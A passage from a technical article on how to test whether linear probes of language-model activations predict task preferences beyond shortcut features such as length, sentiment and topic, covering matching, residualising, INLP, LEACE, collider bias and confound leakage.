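Linear regression on length assumes that a given increase in length always has the same effect. Stratifying avoids this assumption by dividing tasks into groups, such as bands of length, and comparing only within each group. This is equivalent to regressing on an indicator for each group, which subtracts the group's average from every variable. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) controls for dataset this way, regressing both of its variables on dataset indicators and correlating the residuals. For Spearman correlations, it ranks the variables before the regression. Applied to the tasks of Gilg and colleagues, the same calculation would test whether the probe predicts preferences among WildChat prompts and among maths problems, and not just between the two collections. Length still varies within each band, by up to a factor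 of two in a band of 50 to 100 words.

Matching pairs of tasks controls for shortcut features more fully than regression does. The researcher takes two tasks of the same length and topic and checks whether the model picks the one with the higher probe score. A feature with the same value for both tasks can't tilt the choice toward either one, whether or not its effect is linear.

*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) compares raw correlations, partial correlations and matched pairs for methods that estimate how many propositions a sentence contains. Token count had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true number, higher than two of the three probes on sentence embeddings. After controlling for token count, the probes kept partial correlations of 0.40 to 0.49, while those of several established counting tools fell to zero or below. One of these tools, CPIDR, got only 42% of comparisons right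 on pairs of exactly equal length, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking by raw correlation would have put token count ahead of two probes that carried information it lacked.

Matching leaves much less data. A test set of 1,000 tasks has 499,500 possible pairs. With 14 topics of equal size and ten equal bands of length, unrelated to each other, only about 3,600 pairs would match on both, and many of those would share a task. Matching on tone as well would leave even fewer. The remaining pairs may also be unusual. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of matching men and women on physical strength, which discards most of the strongest and weakest people. Similarly, if harmful requests are mostly short and competition problems mostly long, pairs matched on length will come from the range where their lengths overlap, and the probe's accuracy there may not hold for other lengths. Regression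 keeps all the tasks, but it relies on extrapolation where the groups don't overlap.

### Flexible residualising and cross-fitting

The researcher can also make the regression itself more flexible, most simply by adding terms. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* included age squared and the products of sex with age and with age squared. For tasks, one could add the square of log length and the product of log length with each topic, so that length may matter more for stories than for arithmetic problems. The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem still applies because the regression is linear in the new terms.

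If there are as many shortcut features as training tasks, ordinary regression can generally fit the utilities exactly, leaving nothing for the probe to predict. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) describes the double lasso, which handles many features by using penalised regression for both the outcome and the variable of interest. Decision trees or a neural network can also replace the linear regressions. Chernozhukov and colleagues developed the general method, double machine learning, to estimate the effect of one variable while flexible models account for many others.

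A flexible model's residuals have to be computed on tasks it wasn't trained on. A deep enough decision tree can memorise every training utility, which would make its training residuals zero and remove the preference signal. Cross-fitting prevents this by splitting the training tasks into, say, five folds, fitting the utility and activation models on four, and computing residuals for the fifth. The process repeats with each fold held out in turn, so every task gets residuals from models that weren't trained on it. The probe is then trained on the pooled residuals. None of these steps uses the test tasks.

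The "double" refers to residualising both the score and the utility. This matters more here than in ordinary regression because penalised and flexible models remove features imperfectly. Suppose each regression in the worked example removes only 90% of length's contribution. Residualising only the score gives a covariance with utility of 0.42 instead of the correct 0.40, while residualising both gives 0.402. The error falls from 10% of length's original contribution to 1% because the 10% left in the score is multiplied by the 10% left in the utility.

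Fitting a flexible model for each of 5,376 coordinates takes a lot of computation. A test that needs less is to train an ordinary probe on one part of the data, freeze it, and residualise only its score and the utilities on the rest. This tests whether an existing direction predicts utility beyond the features, but it doesn't search for a better direction. A probe direction dominated by length could therefore fail even if another direction in the same activations would have passed.

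### Control tasks

A probe with thousands of weights may also succeed through its own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this capacity in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and training probes to predict it. A probe can do this only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points. Hewitt and Liang call this gap selectivity, and suggest that the network's slight advantage on real tags may come from its greater capacity.

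This design would be of little use for preference. Words recur in new sentences, so a memorised tag helps on the test set, but each prompt appears only once, so a memorised utility does not help on held-out prompts. A probe trained on random utilities should therefore have a held-out correlation near zero, whether the real probe had learned preference or only length.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will produce the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the paper controls for position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so that a probe can succeed only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat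 this second control in all 50 cases. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random success above a random failure, is higher by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The equivalent for preference is to shuffle utilities among tasks with the same topic and similar length. A probe trained on the shuffled utilities can still learn that the model tends to favour stories over forms, but not which stories it favours. If this probe did nearly as well as the real probe, the real probe would be predicting little beyond topic and length.

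Random controls assume that the activations don't already encode the random labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the model reached 74% on random word tags. That score would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper's explanation is that representations which identify words also make the random task learnable.

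Controls can also test the residualising step. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) subtracts the part of a model's activations that simple word vectors predict, and checks how much a probe's accuracy falls. It repeats the subtraction with the vectors assigned to the wrong items, and separately removes random directions that carry the same amount of variance. A researcher who removed length could shuffle the lengths between tasks and repeat the regression. If the probe lost as much accuracy with the shuffled lengths, the original loss would be little evidence that the probe relied on length.

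### Gains over a feature baseline

Two studies from 2026 show how a feature baseline helps interpret a probe's accuracy. Both examine model behavior, so what they measure is closer to choices between tasks than to human labels.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained probes on the activation just before a model answers a factual question and compared each probe with the strongest of four classifiers that had no access to activations. One classifier used the words of the question, another used measurements such as its length, and the other two added its subject area and expected difficulty. The probe that predicted whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer beat the strongest classifier by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B the gain was 2.2 points, within the variation between folds.

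Highly accurate probes did not necessarily improve much on text features. A Qwen probe for whether a question concerned events after the model's training cutoff was 98.2% accurate, but text features alone reached 95.2%, because nearly every such question mentions a year. Kazei notes that the comparison slightly favours the probe, since its figure is the best of 29 layers while the baseline's is the best of four classifiers. Selection alone can produce a margin of a couple of points. Choosing the layer on one set of tasks and reporting the gain on another removes this advantage.

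Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave models conflicting instructions from the developer's system prompt and the user, such as to answer in JSON and to answer in plain prose. A probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two outcomes. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to just under 50%. But a classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of each message and which party made which demand reached 80%. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore report the gain as 17 points over this classifier, rather than 47 points over shuffled labels.

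Even the 17-point gain may partly reflect a shortcut. The baseline adds separate effects for the type of conflict and for who made which demand, with no interaction term. It therefore can't represent a model that writes JSON whoever asks for it, since such a model follows the system prompt when the system prompt asks for JSON and the user when the user does. A probe could detect this habit in the activations and beat the baseline without detecting how the model weighs the two parties. Adding an interaction term to the baseline would show how much of the gain comes from this habit.

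Both papers report baselined gains. A model given both the activations and the features could ignore the features, so the conditional gain is at least as large as the baselined gain, apart from estimation error. Even where the baselined gain is small, as for Llama 3.2 3B, the activations might add more to a classifier that already had the features.

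## Removing a feature's direction from the activations

Residualising an activation requires measuring the length, tone and topic of the text that produced it. A common alternative is to find a direction in the activations that encodes length, remove it, and look for preference in what remains. The algebra is simple, but the direction that best predicts length is usually the wrong one to remove.

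### Projection

Let v be the weights of a linear probe that predicts length, scaled so that v·v = 1. Projecting v out of an activation gives

x′ = x − (v·x)v.

The result scores zero along v, because v·x′ = v·x − (v·x)(v·v) = 0. One can also leave the activations as they are and project v out of the weights w of a preference probe:

w′ = w − (v·w)v.

Both edits produce the same scores, since w·x′ and w′·x are each equal to w·x − (v·x)(v·w). The new weights w′ are perpendicular to v, so their cosine with the length probe is zero, but this does not prove that the score no longer depends on length.

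### Why a zero cosine is not enough

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which holds the covariance of every pair of coordinates. The scores along two directions have the covariance

Cov(w·x, v·x) = wᵀΣv,

whereas the cosine depends on wᵀv. One can be zero without the other, as an example with two coordinates proves.

A preference probe can be orthogonal to a length probe and still produce scores that correlate with length. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. If length equals x₁, the probe v = (1, 0) predicts it perfectly. Projecting v out of a preference probe (w₁, w₂) with w₂ > 0 leaves (0, w₂), which has zero cosine with v. The score is now w₂x₂, which still has a correlation of 0.8 with length.

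The cross-covariance vector c gives the right condition. It lists the covariance of each activation coordinate with length, so for any weights w,

Cov(w·x, length) = w·c.

A score is therefore uncorrelated with length exactly when w is perpendicular to c. In the example, c = (1, 0.8), and (−0.8, 1) is perpendicular to it. The score along that direction is x₂ − 0.8x₁, whose covariance with length is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, but the direction's cosine with the length probe is −0.62. A researcher who chose directions by their cosine with the probe would accept the one whose score correlates 0.8 with length and reject the one whose score is uncorrelated with it.

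If a direction has zero cosine with v, projections onto the two are guaranteed to be uncorrelated only when Σv is a multiple of v, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This holds for every v if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but residual stream activations are far from meeting those conditions.

### Weights and patterns

Brain-imaging researchers ran into this problem earlier, when they read a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain processes something. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes the weights, which it calls a filter, from the activation pattern. The filter is used to extract a signal from the data, and the pattern describes how that signal shows up in the data.

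In one of their examples, two groups of recordings differ in channel 1 but have the same average in channel 2. Channel 1 correlates 0.83 with the group label and channel 2 only 0.04, yet the best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. The noise in the two channels is correlated, so the classifier can use channel 2 to cancel some of the noise in channel 1, which raises the correlation between its output and the group label to 0.92.

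For a single score, Haufe and colleagues' conversion from weights to pattern is

a = Σw / Var(w·x),

the covariance of each channel with the score, divided by the score's variance. Applied to the weights (1, 2), it gives a pattern proportional to (1, 0), which correctly leaves out channel 2.

In the length example, the weights are (1, 0) and the pattern is (1, 0.8), which is the cross-covariance vector c. The pattern of an ordinary least-squares probe for length is always c, because the probe's weights are v = Σ⁻¹c and so Σv = c. For a preference score to be uncorrelated with length, its weights must be perpendicular to this pattern, not to the weights of a length probe. With a ridge penalty, Σv only approximates c. Computing c directly from the activations and the measured lengths is simpler because it doesn't require a probe.

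### Using a residual direction on raw activations

The cross-covariance vector also shows when a probe trained on residualised activations will pick up length again on raw ones. With length as the only feature, the raw score differs from the residualised one, apart from a constant, by

length × (w·c)/Var(length).

This term is zero only if w·c = 0, and training does not ensure this. In the example, the residualised activation is (0, x₂ − 0.8x₁). Its first coordinate is always zero, so ridge regression gives that coordinate no weight, and the probe is (0, w₂). The probe's score has no correlation with length on residualised tasks, but on raw activations it is a multiple of x₂, which has a correlation of 0.8 with length.

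One remedy is to require w·c = 0 during training. In the example, this doesn't reduce accuracy on the residualised tasks, because (−0.8w₂, w₂) makes the same predictions on them as (0, w₂). With several shortcut features, w has to be perpendicular to the cross-covariance vector of each. The other remedy is to keep residualising every new activation, which again requires measuring each feature in each new text.

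### Iterative nullspace projection

Projecting once can leave information about the feature in the activations, so Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, projected repeatedly. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the feature and projects the classifier's weights out of the activations. It repeats both steps on the resulting activations, with a new classifier each time, until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

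"Null It Out: Guarding Protected Attributes by Iterative Nullspace Projection" tested INLP on GloVe, an older system that assigns one vector to each word. A linear classifier could at first tell male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, because INLP removes only what a linear classifier can use.

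INLP can also remove too much. In the two-coordinate example, the first round removes x₁. A new probe can still predict length from x₂, so the second round removes x₂, and nothing remains. This loses the combination x₂ − 0.8x₁, which was uncorrelated with length and could have been the preference signal. Projecting out c takes a single round and keeps that combination.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, compared INLP with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' average vectors. For a feature with two values, this difference points along c. This projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

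### LEACE

Any projection that sends c to zero removes the covariance with length, and there are many of them. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the one that changes the activations least. The name stands for least-squares concept erasure. Write μ for the average activation and C for the matrix whose columns are the cross-covariance vectors of the features. The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

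Here W is the whitening transformation, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WC, and W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, undoes the whitening. LEACE finds the part of the whitened activation that covaries with the features, converts it back to the original coordinates, and subtracts it.

With one feature the formula becomes much simpler. If Σ can be inverted, W = Σ^(−1/2) and P = (Wc)(Wc)ᵀ/(cᵀΣ⁻¹c). Substituting these, and writing v = Σ⁻¹c for the least-squares length probe, gives

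r(x) = x − c · [v·(x − μ)] / (v·c).

So LEACE estimates length with the weights v and subtracts that estimate along the pattern c. The covariance of r(x) with length is then c − c(v·c)/(v·c) = 0. In the example, r(x) = (0, x₂ − 0.8x₁), which is also the regression residual because the activations encode length perfectly. When they encode it imperfectly, the two methods differ, because regression subtracts an amount based on the measured length, while LEACE uses an estimate from the activation. Once fitted, LEACE therefore needs no measurements of new texts. This is a considerable advantage for tone or harmfulness, where each label may require a human or a language-model judge.

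The LEACE projection is generally oblique, meaning that it doesn't move each point to the nearest point in the subspace where it ends up. In the example, it changes the activations by an average squared distance of 1.64, compared with 1.78 for an orthogonal projection that removes c. Projecting out v reduces this average to 1, but leaves the correlation of 0.8.

A preference probe trained on LEACE-erased activations has the problem described above, and will generally pick up length again on raw ones. One can apply LEACE to each new activation first, or build it into the weights:

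w″ = w − [(w·c)/(v·c)] v.

LEACE is very close to the projection at the start of this section. Both subtract a multiple of the length probe v from w, but the multiple in the simple projection makes the cosine with v zero, while the one in LEACE makes the covariance with length zero. For w = (0, 1), the simple projection changes nothing and LEACE gives (−0.8, 1).

Belrose and colleagues prove that after LEACE, no linear classifier can predict a categorical feature, such as topic, better than the best constant guess. The result holds for convex losses, which include the usual training objectives for classifiers. With such a loss, replacing a linear classifier's predictions within each category by their average never increases the expected loss. LEACE leaves zero covariance between the activations and the category labels, so every category has the same average activation. The average prediction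 is therefore also the same for every category, which makes it a constant guess.

For a numerical feature such as word count, the guarantee covers only linear regression with squared error. A classifier might still separate tasks of more than 200 words from shorter ones. Adding an indicator for "more than 200 words" as a second feature would prevent this, but it would remove one more dimension from the activations.

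The number of dimensions removed matters because each one may contain some of the preference signal. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the 768-dimensional activations of BERT, an older language model. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information readable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

These results are exact only on the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error on new data grows with the ratio of coordinates to examples. Gilg and colleagues' Gemma probe had more coordinates than training tasks, so the length probe v would overfit, and LEACE would generally leave some information about length in the activations for new tasks. Removing c by orthogonal projection avoids estimating v, although c has sampling error too. With either method, the researcher should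 check the correlation between the final score and length on held-out tasks.

### When removal damages the target

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that methods like INLP are unsafe even under ideal conditions. They consider a representation in which some coordinates encode only the unwanted feature and predict it perfectly, while others encode only the target. A max-margin probe for the feature places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, so it will still use the target's coordinates if they help to separate those examples. Its weight vector then points partly towards the target, and projecting it out mixes the feature with the target or removes part of the target.

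In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues used length as the unwanted feature. The task was to detect whether a sentence contained a number word such as "fifteen", and they made the sentences with number words longer. They trained a classifier that ignored length, so removing length should not have affected it. But INLP eventually reduced its accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing, and did so faster when length and the label were more strongly correlated.

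Stopping INLP early also made a classifier depend on length, which it had previously ignored. In a dataset where length and the label agreed for 80% of sentences, the classifier's accuracy began to fall at iteration 27. At that point, changing the length of a sentence shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

A drop in a preference probe's accuracy after INLP is therefore weak evidence that the probe relied on the removed feature. Kumar and colleagues expect the same failures from any removal method based on a probing classifier. LEACE uses covariances and doesn't train a classifier, so the max-margin argument doesn't apply to it. But if a model tends to pick long tasks, the coordinates that encode preference will also covary with length, and c will point partly along preference.

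He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose a model picks 70% of long tasks and 30% of short ones, and that a score is 1 for every picked task and 0 for every other. The score is a perfect reading of the picks and contains nothing else about length. Still, its average is 0.7 for long tasks and 0.3 for short ones, so it correlates with length, and erasure has to remove that difference. One way is to subtract 0.4 from every long task:

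| Task | Score before erasure | Score after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Long, picked | 1 | 0.6 |
| Short, picked | 1 | 1 |
| Long, passed over | 0 | −0.4 |
| Short, passed over | 0 | 0 |

Long and short tasks now have the same average score of 0.3. Among the picked tasks, however, long and short ones now get different scores. The gap between a long picked task and a short passed-over one has shrunk from 1 to 0.6, so the probe would get more of these pairs wrong if the scores were noisy. He and colleagues prove that whenever the label and the feature are associated, a linear score that separates picked from passed-over tasks cannot have equal averages for long and short tasks both overall and within each group. The proof uses only the zero covariance, so it also applies to scores on residualised activations.

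As with residualising, the subtraction of 0.4 is over-control if the model really does favour long tasks.

He and colleagues propose a variant of LEACE that removes only the covariance with the feature within each group. For preference, it would remove length separately among the picked tasks and among the others. The score could then correlate with length only as much as the picks do. They tested the variant on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the target and a chest tube as the feature to hide. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE made the diagnosis harder to predict linearly, and the variant recovered most of that loss. The variant could also preserve a real preference for long tasks while removing directions that encode only length, but fitting it requires the preference labels.

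### Steering Arena

Steering Arena, a public game that Soham Padia launched in 2026, shows how hard cosine checks are to interpret. It is a small independent project that has not been peer reviewed, and it concerns human values, not a model's choices. The game uses OLMo-3-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that has not been trained as a chat assistant. Players submit short strings of text, and the server measures how far each string moves the model's activations along a fixed "pro-human" direction.

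To find the direction, Padia used 135 pairs of responses covering 15 values, such as fairness, privacy and empathy. One response in each pair was more favourable to people. He trained a logistic probe on the activations at the last token, then projected out the length and sentiment directions.

Padia later audited the direction. Steering Arena reports that the direction has a cosine of 0.000 with sentiment, 0.002 with length, and 0.15 with a direction that separates taking action from staying passive. For comparison, two random directions in OLMo's 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine with magnitude about 1/√5120 ≈ 0.014.

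The sentiment check would be circular if it used the direction that Padia had already projected out, because the cosine would then be zero by construction. He acknowledged this and built a new sentiment direction from separate positive and negative texts. This improves the check but may not completely remove the circularity. Two unrelated random directions would have a cosine that rounds to 0.000 only about 3% of the time. The new sentiment direction may therefore be nearly the same as the old one, which would again make a value close to zero likely.

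Even in a fully independent check, the meaning of a zero cosine would depend on how the new sentiment direction was computed. If the direction is the difference between the average activations of positive and negative texts, a zero cosine means that the pro-human score has the same average on both sets. But if the direction consists of a probe's weights, the pro-human score could still correlate strongly with sentiment when the cosine is zero.

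Two directions can have a low cosine and still rank most pairs the same way. Padia found that action against inaction alone separates the training pairs at 0.84, because the better response often does something constructive while the worse one does nothing. The pro-human probe ranked held-out pairs almost perfectly. If 0.84 is the share of pairs that the action score ranks correctly, the two scores agree on roughly 84% of the pairs, even though the cosine between their directions is only 0.15. In a later version of the game, Padia also removed the action direction, which lowered the cosine to 0.004, but even a cosine that low doesn't show that the two scores rank pairs differently.

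For his most informative check, he wrote six pairs of options instead of using cosines. In each pair, both options are equally active and assertive, but one is kind and the other cruel, such as treating everyone with respect versus humiliating them. The kind option scored higher along the direction in all six pairs, with a gap about 74% as large as on the training pairs. Random guessing would get all six right with a probability of 1 in 64, so the direction probably encodes more than action. But kind options tend to use more positive words than cruel ones, so these pairs do little to rule out sentiment. A more direct test would be to measure the sentiment of many new texts and correlate it with their scores along the direction.

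## How a shortcut can survive the controls

A residual direction can predict preference because it still encodes a shortcut feature. The researcher may have left the feature out of the regression, measured it badly, or assumed the wrong shape for its effect. The control itself can also create a signal, as can mistakes in splitting and scoring the data.

### Features left out

Regression removes only the features that the researcher has measured. Suppose the choice prompt tells the model to pick a "task", and the model picks prompts phrased as instructions over those phrased as questions because instructions look more like tasks. The activations encode phrasing, so a probe can use it to predict the picks. Controls for length, tone and topic would leave most of this signal in place.

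The direct test is to record the phrasing of each prompt and add it to the regression. But the researcher can't do this for features she hasn't thought of. For those, she can at best work out how strong an omitted feature would have to be to explain the result.

### Features measured with error

A control can fail even when the right feature is in the regression. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, give the example of ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. They simulated 120 days on which temperature was the only link between the two. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat left it at 0.33.

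The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that true temperature accounted for 40% of their variance and noise for the rest. Days with the same rating still differed in temperature, so sales still predicted deaths. Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times and found a spurious partial correlation in 92% of the runs.

The same thing can happen with sentiment. Suppose a model's preference depends only on the true sentiment of a task, and its utilities have a correlation of 0.6 with that sentiment. The researcher's sentiment labels have a reliability of 0.7, so their correlation with true sentiment is √0.7 ≈ 0.84. The direction reads sentiment from the activations, and its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with true sentiment. If the errors are independent, the researcher will observe these correlations:

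- score and utility: 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57
- score and label: 0.95 × 0.84 = 0.79
- utility and label: 0.6 × 0.84 = 0.50

The partial correlation between score and utility, controlling for the label, is then

(0.57 − 0.79 × 0.50) / √((1 − 0.79²)(1 − 0.50²)) ≈ 0.33.

This direction encodes sentiment and nothing else about preference. It still passes the control because it measures sentiment better than the labels do, so it predicts the part of sentiment that the labels miss. Even labels with a reliability of 0.9 would leave a partial correlation of 0.16.

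Collecting more tasks makes the mistake look more statistically significant. With 1,000 test tasks, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.03, so a correlation of 0.33 would be roughly ten standard errors from zero. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that even with correlations of only 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, a sample of 30,000 produces false positives 25% of the time instead of the nominal 5%.

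They recommend structural equation models, which include the reliability of each measurement in the fit. In the sentiment example, the correction amounts to dividing the product of the two label correlations, about 0.40, by the reliability of 0.7. The result is about 0.57, which makes the numerator of the partial correlation zero.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of reliability. A researcher could estimate reliability by having two judges label the same tasks and correlating their labels. But if the judges are language models, they may make the same mistakes, such as reading sarcasm as cheerfulness, and the estimate will then be too high. Assuming a reliability of 0.8 when the true value is 0.7 would leave a corrected partial correlation of 0.19.

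### How strong an omitted feature would have to be

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, show how to calculate the strength an omitted feature would need to remove a regression result. To apply their method to a probe, the researcher freezes it and regresses the utilities of held-out tasks on its score and the measured features. If r is the partial correlation between score and utility, then

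f² = r²/(1 − r²)

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

For r = 0.50, f² is 1/3 and the robustness value (RV) is about 0.43. An omitted feature would remove the result if it explained 43% of the variance left in the score after the controls, and 43% of the variance left in utility after the controls and the score. That is a partial correlation of 0.66 with each. A feature that explained less than 43% of both could not remove the result.

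However, a feature can explain much less than 43% of the remaining variance in either the score or utility if it explains enough of the variance in the other. A feature that explained 90% of the remaining variance in the score would need to explain only about 4% of the remaining variance in utility. This is a serious weakness for probes, because a direction in the activations can encode a feature almost perfectly.

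In the sentiment example, true sentiment explains 74% of the variance in the score that the labels leave unexplained, so it removes the result while explaining only 4% of the remaining variance in utility. This happens even though the robustness value is 0.29, which seems fairly reassuring. A researcher should therefore consider separately how strongly the score could correlate with an omitted feature.

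The method measures how a linear regression coefficient would change, although the omitted features may act nonlinearly or in combination. It assumes the researcher would want to control for the omitted feature, but if the feature is part of preference, removing it would be over-control. The method doesn't estimate how likely it is that such a feature exists. A larger sample doesn't make the estimate more robust to omitted features, though Cinelli and Hazlett provide a second version of the robustness value that also accounts for sampling error.

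"Making Sense of Sensitivity" compares an omitted feature with a measured one to judge whether the omitted feature could plausibly be strong enough to overturn a result. Its example is a study of how being injured in attacks on villages in Darfur affected people's attitudes to peace. The benchmark is gender. Attackers singled out women for sexual violence, so one could argue that no omitted feature is as closely related to being harmed. Researchers know much less about what drives a model's choices, so a similar claim about length or topic would be harder to defend.

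### Nonlinear effects

A linear control removes only the straight-line part of a feature's effect. Suppose a model favours emotional tasks over neutral ones. The researcher codes gloomy, neutral and cheerful tasks as −1, 0 and 1, and their average utilities are 1, 0 and 1. If the groups are equally large, the best-fitting straight line is flat, so the regression subtracts the same amount from every task. A direction that encodes emotional intensity then predicts utility as well as it did before the control.

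Such a direction is plausible because Tigges and colleagues found a separate direction for emotionally loaded words, whether positive or negative. Arena voters also preferred both very positive and very negative answers to neutral ones.

Interactions can survive the controls in the same way. If the model favours long stories but short forms, the two effects of length may cancel in the regression, so both remain in the residuals.

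A researcher can test for this by training one decision tree to predict the residual utilities from the shortcut features and another to predict the residual scores from the same features. If both trees succeed on held-out tasks and their predictions are correlated, the linear control has failed to remove an effect shared by the utilities and the scores. In the sentiment case, giving each of the three groups its own indicator variable would remove it.

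### Leakage from the control

Residualising can also add information about a feature to the activations. The subtracted prediction x̂ depends on the task's measured features, so a nonlinear probe may recover those features from the residual. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in medical and other datasets.

A coordinate that is always 0 or 1 might average 0.50 for short tasks and 0.51 for long ones. Subtracting each group's average leaves values of −0.50 and 0.50 for short tasks, and −0.51 and 0.49 for long ones. The two groups now have the same average, so a linear probe can't use this coordinate to predict length, but a decision tree can separate them perfectly because no value occurs in both groups.

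Hamdan and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the feature to remove was the label itself. They trained a decision tree to predict which bank customers would take out a term deposit. Regressing the label out of every input raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.98, when it should have made prediction harder. They then shuffled each input across customers, which destroyed any real relation to the label. Regressing out the label still raised the AUROC, from 0.48 to 0.99, so the regression must have added information about the label to the inputs.

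When Hamdan and colleagues linearly residualised their benchmark datasets, logistic regression got worse, as it should. A linear probe on linearly residualised activations is therefore much less exposed to leakage than a small neural network or a decision tree. Coarse measurements increase the risk for nonlinear probes. In a 2022 preprint of the same work, they found that rounding a random input to its first digit was enough to cause leakage. Researchers often store activations in 16-bit formats that keep only a few significant digits, which might have a similar effect.

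In a clinical example from the preprint, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, used 6,016 measurements of speech from 126 people to detect attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, with an AUROC of 0.71. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score raised the AUROC to 0.86. With depression as the only control, it was 0.91, and it was still 0.84 when Hamdan and colleagues shuffled the speech measurements before regressing out depression. Much of the apparent improvement therefore probably came from the depression scores.

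A researcher should suspect leakage if a probe becomes more accurate after a control, but the increase alone doesn't prove it. Removing length can also raise a correlation by reducing noise in the score. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (2025) infers leakage from a small improvement after controlling for sex, age and education. It would be stronger evidence if shuffled inputs predicted the label.

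The shuffling test can also miss leakage. Hamdan and colleagues simulated an input that was related to the target only through a binary confound. Regressing out the confound raised the share of variance explained from 0.29 to 0.42, but the share stayed near zero when they shuffled the inputs. They detected the leakage only when they shuffled within each group of the confound, and they know of no test that can rule leakage out.

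### Controlling for a common effect

The false signal from controlling for reply length, which both preference and difficulty affect, is an example of collider bias. A collider is a common effect of two variables. Suppose difficulty and utility are uncorrelated, and reply length has a correlation of 0.5 with each. Controlling for reply length gives difficulty and utility a partial correlation of

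(0 − 0.5 × 0.5)/0.75 = −0.33.

A direction that encodes how easy a task is would then appear to predict preference, with a partial correlation of 0.33, although it would not predict preference without the control.

Correlations alone can't show which variables are colliders, because different causal diagrams can produce the same correlations. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (2025) makes this point about energy intake, sodium intake and blood pressure. Sodium intake could be a common cause of the other two or a step by which one affects the other, and the correlations and the statistical test could be the same in both cases.

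The researcher therefore has to rely on what she knows about the order of events, and she can report the result with and without each doubtful control. A signal that appears only when the regression includes reply length is especially suspect.

Filtering the data can have the same effect without any regression. Suppose a model refuses tasks that are harmful or that it dislikes for other reasons, and the researcher drops every refused task. The harmful tasks that remain will mostly be ones the model likes for other reasons, so harmfulness will seem to reduce preference less than it does in the full set. Repeating the analysis with the refused tasks included would reveal this.

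### Choosing after seeing the results

A researcher who tries enough layers will find one where the residual direction seems to predict utility by chance. Suppose she tries 60 layers at five token positions, and no direction has any real partial correlation with utility. With 1,000 test tasks, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.03. If the 300 estimates were independent, the largest would typically be about 0.09, nearly three standard errors above zero. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the largest estimate would typically be somewhat lower in practice.

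Choosing the controls makes this worse, because ten optional features can form 1,024 sets. Making all these choices on validation tasks removes the bias.

It also helps to decide in advance how to interpret the result. Kirin did this when comparing a network that reads two replies together with one that scores each reply separately. Kirin would conclude that the first network had an advantage if the 95% interval for its lead was entirely above zero, and that any advantage was no more than one point if the interval was entirely below one. Any other result would leave the question open. The lead was 0.7 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.4, so Kirin reported the comparison as unresolved.

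### Three artefacts in a study of human preference

The first version of Kirin's paper reported much stronger results than the corrected one. A nonlinear evaluator picked the reply that people preferred in 95.2% of pairs in the first version, but only 64.7% after correction. The accuracy of the linear probe described earlier fell from 84.5% to 61.5%. An error involving the order of the replies had inflated the evaluator's score, and an error in how Kirin split the data had inflated the probe's. A third error, in how the text was cut to length, made the results of an intermediate correction too low.

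The evaluator read both replies together, and a positive score meant it favoured the first. Kirin had trained it with the replies in random order but always put the preferred reply first when testing it. Rerunning this test gave an accuracy of 94.9%, which fell to 19.2% when the preferred reply came second. In about three quarters of pairs, the evaluator favoured whichever reply came first.

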